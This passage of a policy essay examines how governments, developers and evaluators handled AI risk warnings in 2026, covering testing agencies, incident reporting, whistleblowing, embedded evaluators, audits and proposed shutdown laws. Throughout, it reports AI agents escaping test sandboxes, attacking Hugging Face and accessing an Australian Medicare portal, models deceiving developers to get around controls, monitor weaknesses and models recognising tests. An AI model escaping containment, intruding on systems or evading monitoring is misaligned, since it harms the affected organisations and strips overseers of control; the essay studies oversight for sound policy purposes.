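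Trump's post does not deny that AI can be dangerous, and his administration had held back models from two companies in June. His stated reasons for rejecting fixed rules concern their drawbacks. This looks more like a deliberate trade-off than disbelief, although a leader who thought the danger was large would find that trade-off harder to defend. The case against a given rule also depends on how much it would slow American companies and how close their Chinese competitors are. A duty to report accidents, for instance, would delay companies far less than a long ban on training.

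Disbelief is harder to rule out in a dispute about encryption, the mathematics that keeps online messages and payments private. Hashim and colleagues report that in early December, after new disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic, the NSA called for "immediate" action to upgrade encryption standards. On 3 December, the White House said that its AI task force and the companies had repeated the government's view that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

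Both statements can be true. A weakness that few attackers can exploit today may still need fixing now, because replacing encryption in millions of systems takes years. But a hospital manager who heard only the White House's version could reasonably conclude that the upgrade can wait.

### Money and access

The American and British testing bodies have different strengths.

| | CAISSI, United States | AISI, United Kingdom |
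|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $10 million | Roughly $80 million |
| Access to unreleased models | By agreement with developers | By agreement with developers |
| If a developer refuses | No power of its own, but the Commerce Department can apply export controls | No power to demand access |
| Who hears its findings | The Commerce Department and, informally, a White House office | The government, including the prime minister |
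| Publication | Stopped during 2026 | Continues |

*The British figure follows from the Associated Press's estimate that CAISSI receives about one-eighth as much as AISI.*

CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. The Associated Press reports that the government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since filled in. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its safety findings. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, had already asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

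In October, the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to a report by The Information cited in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The move could bring warnings to decision makers faster but also adds to critics' fear of political interference. Publishing the findings, even after a delay, would let outsiders check whether officials had softened them.

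AISI has tested leading models since November 2023 and published a broad account of the results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But it is not guaranteed access to new models. In September 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The US government can pressure the companies that make the most capable American models far more easily than the UK government can, so AISI has less influence over them than its American counterpart, despite having a larger budget.

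### The letter to Britain's prime minister

Britain's clearest official warning is de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), which AISI's directors wrote on 29 November. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, quotes its main claims. AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and the directors wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human involvement, "has come a lot closer in recent months". They added that current safety techniques have significant limitations and that there is "no reliable evidence" these techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. They believed, though they remained "highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control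 them.

These claims need different amounts of evidence. The remark about safety techniques is the easiest to defend, since a critic would need reliable evidence that the techniques will work on systems nobody has built. The claim about self-improvement fits METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic, but faster progress with human researchers doesn't establish that AI can soon make progress without them. The conclusion is a forecast that depends on how fast both abilities and safety methods improve, and the directors had good reason to hedge it. But "highly uncertain", like OpenAI's "cannot rule out", leaves readers to guess the probability.

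The warning reached Burnham, the person with the most authority, quickly and intact. He read the letter's conclusion, including the words about uncertainty, to a parliamentary committee on 30 November and had AISI publish the letter that afternoon. He had already discussed the danger with AISI and had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, so the letter probably put on record advice he had heard before.

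In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Prime Minister Burnham called for international agreement on four principles: people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers must report what they know, independent experts must be able to check developers' work, and AI must serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. He wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to adopt the principles as a "Manchester Compact" while Britain leads the group in 2027.

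Much of the domestic response deals with cyberattacks, because days earlier an attack had forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. Burnham said AI had helped the attackers, although investigators had not yet established who they were. He also said Britain had seen more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The government promised to review every department's defences and pass a bill requiring essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The Budget added £500 million for testing AI, defending against attacks, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but the announcement did not give AISI's share.

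These measures could limit the damage from AI-assisted hacking, but they don't address the letter's main concern, that developers could lose control of systems they are building. The compact would address it, but leaders are not due to sign it until a summit in November 2027. At the pace AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of hacking tasks that models can complete would grow almost sixfold by then. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait that long. For the meantime, he asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with testing, which they can decline.

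His announcement named no bill that would let AISI demand a model or stop a release. He clearly knew of the warning and gave no sign of disbelieving it, so the lack of a bill must have another explanation. He may have made a deliberate trade-off to protect investment and developers' cooperation, or he may have thought that a British law would have little effect on training in California. A government with so little influence over training has not overridden the warning in the way an executive does by choosing not to stop a launch, although Parliament could still set conditions for selling models in Britain.

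### Australia and the Medicare portal

Australia's government could not act on its clearest warning until 10 September 2026, when OpenAI told it about the incident. On 18 June, OpenAI's agents had gained access to a portal that holds statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of the access in August. A hearing followed in October.

Two separate failures account for the 84 days between the access and the notice. OpenAI took 44 to 74 days to detect the access, depending on when in August it did so, and another 10 to 40 days to pass on the warning. Better monitoring would have shortened only the first delay, because OpenAI already knew about the access when the second began. The company may have spent the second delay working out what its agents had done, but a short preliminary notice would have let Australian staff check the portal themselves.

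OpenAI admitted the attack on Hugging Face during those 84 days, but that news gave Australian officials no particular reason to suspect that a Medicare website had also been accessed. The government failed to act before September because it did not know about the incident, not because it disbelieved a warning or put other priorities first. OpenAI's delay needs a different explanation, and the dates alone don't show whether staff thought the access was trivial or worried about the publicity.

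A rule like the one planned in Britain would not have solved this problem by itself, because it requires the organisation under attack to report, and an organisation can't report an intrusion it has not noticed. In the Medicare case, the developer whose agents did the hacking had the first clear evidence.

### The European Union's unused strength

The European Commission has the legal powers that AISI lacks, but it does not appear to have announced any fine, restriction or withdrawal of a general-purpose model since those powers took effect in August 2026. It may have asked developers for documents privately, and four months is a short time for a new regulator to build a case.

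The law may also give the Commission little authority over incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, because the model that led the attack was never intended for the European market. The Commission may therefore have been silent because it lacked information, judged the danger to be small, put European growth first, or had no clear authority. Its announcements do not show which explanation is correct, but it could help by publishing how many requests for information it has made and how many evaluations it has begun.

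### Does a visible incident bring action?

Many people hope that governments will act once AI causes a visible but limited disaster, often called a warning shot. This hope is reasonable because politicians can dismiss a test score as artificial more easily than an actual attack with victims. An attack also gives leaders who already wanted to act a reason that voters understand. After the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war in October 1962, it took them less than a year to set up a direct line between their capitals and sign a treaty banning most nuclear tests.

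Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that people dismiss signs of danger from AI. Developers can treat each alarming event as a separate fault, fix it and continue. The experiments on near misses give this some support, since an attack that does little lasting damage might reassure as many officials as it alarms.

The months after July 2026 offer a first test. The attack on Hugging Face was public and new, and an AI developer admitted responsibility for it. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work, so the two developers did not simply shrug. Governments moved more slowly:

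- In October, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its first meeting commissioned a report on the risks from hacking, biological weapons and loss of control, and ordered work on incident reporting, as Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, describe.
- The same month, Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, backed a "kill switch" for models that "go rogue", according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*.
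- In November, California proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*.

By early December, developers had signed a voluntary accord with the White House, but Congress had passed none of the several strict bills before it.

AI also became an election issue. In the November midterms, Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. This is surprising if voters rarely reward prevention, as the studies of disaster spending suggest. But the question combined AI with data centres, which some voters may oppose for reasons unrelated to escaping agents, so the poll can't isolate the effect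 of the attack.

The order of events also weakens the case for warning shots. The American government took its strongest known steps, the export controls on Anthropic and the limit on GPT-5.6, in June, before the attack, in response to evidence of what models could do. In November, a report on how much AI had accelerated Anthropic's own research helped raise alarm. Government action did not require a visible disaster, and more than four months after one occurred, neither the United States nor Britain had passed a binding national law in response.

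Too little time has passed to conclude that it never will. Legislatures are slow, and the new Congress does not meet until January. The attack also did limited harm, so the response is weak evidence of what governments would do after an attack that shut down hospitals.

The effect of a warning shot should also depend on why a government has not acted. Suppose a leader thinks a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening, and that acting would avert a loss of 20 but cause a loss of 4. The expected loss from waiting is 2, so the leader waits. An incident that raises the chance to 30% raises that expected loss to 6, which justifies acting. But if the leader thinks acting would cause a loss of 15, because slowing down would give China an advantage, the same incident would not be enough. The chance of catastrophe would have to exceed 75%. Trump's stated objection is of this second kind. Evidence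 that a particular safeguard would delay American companies only slightly might influence him more than another attack.

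## Reporting, outside inspection and early-warning bodies

Australia's government could do nothing about the intrusion into its Medicare portal for 84 days because nobody had told it. US airlines had a similar problem in 1974. That autumn, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and narrowly missed a ridge. United warned its own pilots, but other airlines did not hear about it. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the ridge, killing all 92 people on board.

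### Reporting incidents and near misses

The TWA crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has collected near misses since 1976. A pilot who descends too early sends a report to NASA, which runs the system because it has no power to punish pilots. Analysts read the report, call the pilot if something is unclear, and remove the pilot's name. If other crews could make the same mistake, the analysts alert the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation.

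Pilots also benefit from reporting. The FAA doesn't use these reports to punish anyone, except for crimes and accidents, and it waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days and has had no other violation in five years.

The system has collected about two million reports, but its effect on safety is harder to establish. Fatal airline accidents have become much rarer since 1976, but aircraft, training and instruments that warn of high ground have also improved. Reporting systems can also miss most of what they are meant to record. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department estimated that hospitals' reporting systems had captured only 14% of the harm patients suffered, partly because staff did not recognise events as harm they should report.

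For AI, shared reports would mainly fix the failure to pass warnings between organisations, and they could also prompt other developers to look for the same problem. Anthropic started looking for break-ins by its models only because OpenAI had admitted the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI had told other developers in May that agents were escaping its tests, Anthropic might have found the break-ins by its own models two months earlier.

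Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents without undue delay, and a voluntary code allows two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

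These rules are much weaker on near misses than the aviation system. The EU defines a serious incident by harm that has already happened. California mostly does too, but its definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would qualify only if it met that description. The duty to report also falls on the company, and an engineer who admits to wrongly letting a test continue doesn't get the kind of protection a pilot gets for admitting a mistake.

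Nine full-time analysts could read 30,000 reports in a year if each took half an hour. That weakens an objection developers may raise, that a wider reporting duty would overwhelm officials with trivial cases when there were already tens of thousands of incidents to examine in September. A more serious objection is that a detailed report could teach attackers how to get around a safeguard. Removing identifying details, as NASA does, would protect the person who reports, but an AI agency would also have to hold back technical details until developers had fixed the flaw.

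### Protecting staff who raise concerns

A company can report only what its managers know and choose to disclose. Staff who can bypass their managers have another way to escalate warnings.

Under California's law, developers may not punish employees who work on catastrophic risks if they report that the public faces a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give the person who reported a concern a monthly update on what they have done about it, and brief directors every quarter. Since August 2026, a general EU law against retaliation has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act.

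Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees brought 17% of them to light. In health care, where a whistleblower can receive a share of the money that the government recovers, the figure was 41%, compared with 14% in other industries. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the whistleblower was fired, resigned under pressure or was given significantly different responsibilities. The study could include only frauds that came to light, so it can't show how many employees stayed silent. But it suggests that people respond to incentives and that formal protection is often not enough.

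Fraud is also easier to recognise as wrongdoing than a doubtful test result. An employee who thinks colleagues have misread a log may have no breach to report and no proof of a specific danger. Even an anonymous report is easy to trace when only four people worked on the test. A channel that accepted such doubts would attract more mistaken reports and more leaks of trade secrets, so there is good reason to send them to an independent reviewer inside the company before anyone takes them outside.

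A recent dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to distinguish retaliation from the protection of secrets. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's work on the Hugging Face attack. The stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. The firings may have been justified, but thezvi points out that they could still discourage other employees from talking to outsiders.

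No public figures show how often staff at AI companies use these channels or what happens afterwards. Developers could publish how many concerns they receive and how many lead to a change, without naming anyone.

### Independent investigation

When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board sends its own investigators. The board is independent of the FAA, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the airline. It can demand evidence but cannot punish anyone, and nobody can use its report in a lawsuit for damages. It usually publishes the basic facts within about a month, then takes a year or two to establish the probable cause. Its recommendations aren't binding.

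The Decoder describes a similar proposal by METR for serious incidents involving AI agents. Developers would log all incidents, and independent researchers would lead or closely review the investigation of the worst. They would establish what the agents did, whether they deceived people or worked together, and whether training had rewarded the behaviour. They would also judge whether the developer's planned fix addressed the cause. METR says that investigators need to be able to:

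- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour
- read complete records of the incident, or work in the environments where it happened
- interview staff
- search the training data for similar incidents

A more thorough investigation would also retrain a model without some of its data to find out whether that data had caused the behaviour.

An inquiry of this kind would help people interpret warnings better. Engineers fixed the flaw that OpenAI's agents had used in early July, but did not ask why the agents were looking for flaws, and the agents soon found another. An outside investigator would be less likely to assume that a patch had solved the problem. The six-day investigation by METR and Redwood Research in August showed that outsiders can learn a great deal from agents' records. But it did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its staff's decisions, so it did not fully test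 the air-crash model.

METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. A typical air-crash investigation takes 18 months. If the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every 4.7 months, it would increase 14-fold during an inquiry that long. Publishing basic facts early, as the aviation board does, would reduce this problem. Investigators would also need legal powers, because a developer that can refuse an investigation can also limit its scope.

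Lawsuits can force companies to produce evidence, but they discourage openness. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A company facing such a suit has reason to have its lawyers review every statement about what went wrong. The aviation board avoids some of this problem by keeping its findings out of damages cases.

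### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with continuing access to its models and staff. Such an evaluator could find a problem when the only sign of it is an odd entry in a log, whereas an air-crash investigator arrives after the damage is done. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to such a scheme, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it.

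Anthropic started first, on 15 October, when it gave six METR employees office space, company computers and access to tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that staff can talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues, except about customers' data, legally privileged material and the design of Anthropic's models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can remove information in a few predefined categories, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified.

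METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Others get less information, and those in Anthropic's lowest tier, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, need the company's approval before they publish.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four organisations.

| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | It can publish what staff say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. |
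| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed. |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers. |

*The first phase of OpenAI's programme, as thezvi describes it.*

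Altman had promised "employee-like access", but the projects are short and their subjects are fixed. Apollo's team has four months and Transluce's has six weeks. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four teams seem able to talk to staff and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

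That rule weakens the scheme where it could help most. The people who saw agents escape in May, or who advised against stopping the run in June, might not be on an approved list. An employee who disagrees with a manager is also less likely to speak if the company will hear of the conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that the industry has no standards yet for such work. It also said it expects to deepen the relationships over time. As thezvi notes, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

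There is some evidence that outside evaluators working inside a company find things its own staff have missed. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes an earlier pilot, separate from the investigation of the attack. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. They found several weaknesses in the system that monitors agents, including one that could have let many of an agent's actions go unchecked. OpenAI said it had fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. One pilot can't show how many weaknesses the two researchers missed.

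The scheme is limited by its number of staff. Anthropic compares it to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, which sells security services, replied in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get rotating teams of examiners and decades of examined procedures. He added that six people with an employee's access also receive as many documents as an employee does, and will spend most of their time keeping up. Krell's employer has a commercial interest in security, but his point about staffing is hard to dispute.

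Research on banks gives the comparison some support. In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser compared similar American banks that received different amounts of attention from supervisors. Banks that received more attention had less risky loans and steadier results, and their profits and growth were no lower. Bank examiners, however, have legal powers.

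Outside inspection may not be enough, even when inspectors find problems. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Examiners had detected problems and told the bank, but had not made it fix them in time. An AI evaluator with no power to order fixes would be in a weaker position than those examiners, except that it could publish its findings.

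Developers object that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. To prevent this, OpenAI escorted the researchers in its pilot and kept their devices on the premises. Such precautions protect trade secrets without restricting what an evaluator may conclude. Another risk is capture, in which evaluators come to see matters as the company does, or soften a report so that the company will invite them back. Rotating staff would reduce the first problem, and longer contracts that a developer cannot cancel after an unfavorable report would reduce the second.

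### The accord and its auditors

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, extended outside checks to more companies. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to four layers of control, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent board committee receives the results and makes sure problems are fixed.

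The board committee is the most useful addition, because a warning can reach it without going through the chief executive. In December the companies set dates for these measures. CNA reports that they are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They also "aim" to have the board committee meet by the January date.

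Hiring an auditor by a deadline does little to ensure a good audit. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own. The accord also creates no legal duty.

A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how much the choice of auditor can matter. Factories there had to hire and pay firms to measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues describe changing the rules for about half of 473 plants. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had a second team recheck some of the readings. Under the old rules, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was really above it. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied,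 and the plants went on to pollute less.

The trial changed how auditors were paid, assigned and checked all at once, so it can't show which change mattered most. Smoke is also far easier to measure than the reliability of an AI safeguard. But there is no apparent reason why AI auditors would find it easier to disappoint a client. The six companies could copy the design cheaply by paying into a common fund that assigns the auditors.

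Illinois has passed an audit law, which is stronger than a pledge because the state can enforce it. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked Congress to require audits nationwide, arguing that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow". Mandatory audits could delay releases and cost a small developer proportionally more than a large one, so a sensible law would apply only to the most capable models. Nobody has yet shown that audits of AI developers prevent harm.

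### Bodies that assemble weak signals

An auditor at one company cannot see whether a rival had the same odd result last week. Jen Easterly, who led CISA from 2021 to 2025, proposed a remedy in an article that the Oman Observer published in August. The American government would convene a weekly AI risks council of technical leaders from the main developers and senior intelligence and security officials. They would review incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including those of Chinese models, and ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation was and what to do if it was true.

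Each meeting would produce a classified assessment with the evidence for and against each scenario. The assessment would go to one White House official, who could order more government tests, convene an emergency response or take the matter to the president. Easterly says the plan needs no new law or agency.

The council would fix how warnings are interpreted and escalated, the steps at which the Phoenix memo and the June alert at OpenAI failed. Naming one official also makes it harder for everyone to assume that someone else is dealing with a warning. Easterly supports the idea by citing a CISA scheme in which competing companies shared information about cyber threats. That scheme suggests rivals will cooperate when the government convenes them, but it does not show that they would report their own models' misbehaviour.

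A body created to connect scattered warnings can still miss them. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States set up the National Counterterrorism Center to combine intelligence. In November 2009, a Nigerian man told an American embassy that he was worried about his son's extremism. On Christmas Day, the son boarded a flight to Detroit with a bomb in his underwear, but it did not explode properly. A Senate committee later found 14 points of failure, several of them at the Center.

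A weekly search for the most dangerous explanation could also produce many false alarms, as Team B did with the Soviet Union. Easterly's requirement to record the evidence against each scenario helps, and indicators agreed in advance would help more. Secrecy is harder to avoid, and if the assessments stay classified, outsiders cannot tell whether the official ignored one.

The Super Intelligence Force that President Trump created in October resembles the council in some respects. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* says that it reports directly to Trump and his chief of staff, so a warning would pass through few people before reaching him. But its stated task is to keep America in the lead in AI, which gives it a reason to discount warnings that call for slowing down. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility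 Accord* (2026) says that the force must report on risks and opportunities within 120 days, which would be around the start of February 2027, whereas Easterly wanted an assessment every week.

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a more elaborate system, modelled on the bank regulation that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Regulators had examined banks one at a time and missed dangers that built up across all of them. Mehta thinks AI oversight has the same gap, because a trick that defeats one developer's safeguards may defeat several others' before anyone shares information about it. The system would cover models that developers use internally.

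One layer of the system handles warnings. Anyone who finds a danger, such as a company's testers or an independent researcher, sends a standard report to a government coordinator. The coordinator judges how serious the danger is and passes the report to a group of specialists in hacking, biology, loss of control or model theft. Each group has plans agreed in advance, such as cutting a model off from the network. This would fix how warnings are escalated, because nobody would have to work out whom to tell in the middle of an incident.

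The other layer sets safeguards in advance, using three measures. The first estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the computing power used in training. A is the model's autonomy and R is its reach, meaning the share of other systems and users it could affect. Both run from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely used models in the industry. If C is 100, A is 0.8 and R is 0.01, the score (C × A × R) is 0.8. If the model is then connected to many more systems and R rises to 0.5, the score rises to 40, and the developer would have to test the model more, isolate it more strictly or deploy it more slowly.

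Another measure counts the hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, weighted by their independence and access. As an illustration, Mehta suggests a weight of 1 for full access and 0.2 for testers who can only send the model questions. Five hundred hours by a fully independent team would count as 500 with access to the model's internals and 100 without it. The remaining measure scores how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

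These formulas would reward developers for giving outsiders real access, but the attack on Hugging Face exposes a weakness in the first. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be in a sandbox, so on paper their reach was almost zero. Mehta anticipates this and sets a minimum value of R for very capable models, but the right minimum depends on how likely the sandbox is to fail, which OpenAI had badly misjudged. The formula also scales A against the industry's most advanced model. If every developer's models became twice as autonomous, A would stay the same, and the formula would not reflect the increased danger unless computing power grew too. Mehta also proposes an index of how fast the industry is advancing, which might make up for this. The consistency score is vulnerable to models that recognise a test.

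Mehta presents the system as a voluntary pilot and suggests testing it with exercises. No government has tried it, and neither of the two American agencies that would coordinate it can require developers to report. AI developers also have nothing comparable to the standard accounts that banks took decades to develop.

Warnings between governments are at an even earlier stage. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported in mid-November that the United States and China had discussed an emergency mechanism for notifying each other of serious AI incidents, but that it was not yet working. Until it is, such warnings depend mainly on direct contact between senior officials.

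### Who could stop a model

Reports, evaluators and councils can bring a warning to someone's attention, but they do little if that person overrides it. Several proposals in Washington would let someone outside the company decide instead.

| Proposal | Who tests | Who can stop a model | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July | Independent organisations licensed by a new official in the Commerce Department | The commerce secretary | When a company's actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk", including during development |
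| Anthropic's draft, reported in October | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department and whom developers can pay | A federal judge, at the department's request | When there is a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Senate talks, as of September | Developers, with government auditors able to test for themselves | The government, subject to challenge in court | Still under negotiation |

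*The details come from WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* and Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).*

The FRONTIER Act would put the heaviest duties, including audits and incident reports, on the largest developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The Act would also cover development, which matters because a rule that applied only at release would not have covered the model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

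Anthropic's draft bill would require evaluators to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing an assessment. It would also protect whistleblowers and require incident reports, but override state rules on audits and reporting critical incidents, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. Only a judge could suspend a model. Anthropic has an interest in that clause because the government forced it in June to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Requiring a judge protects developers from officials who might punish a company for political reasons, but going to court takes time. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

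The word "imminent" in both texts may cause more trouble than the choice between a secretary and a judge. Suppose holding back a model costs $100 million and would avert a possible loss of $1 billion. Under the rule pL > C, the government should act if the chance of that loss is above 10%. A court might not call a 10% chance imminent, and a government that had to wait for stronger proof would often act too late. A law could instead require developers to show that their safeguards work before release, so that doubt about safety would count against releasing the model. Senator Maria Cantwell published a framework in October that takes this approach. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* says that independent auditors would have to verify a developer's safeguards before it released a model.

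Bills expire if they have not passed when this Congress ends in January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Cantwell could then chair the Senate committee that handles them. Trump has suggested that he would not sign new rules. He may object out of disbelief as well as concern for the burden on companies, since he called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, counts at least 250 Democrats in the new House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even a united party would need 40 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. Wiblin sees signs that whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reporting could win that many Republican votes, but he doubts that rules strong enough to slow development could.
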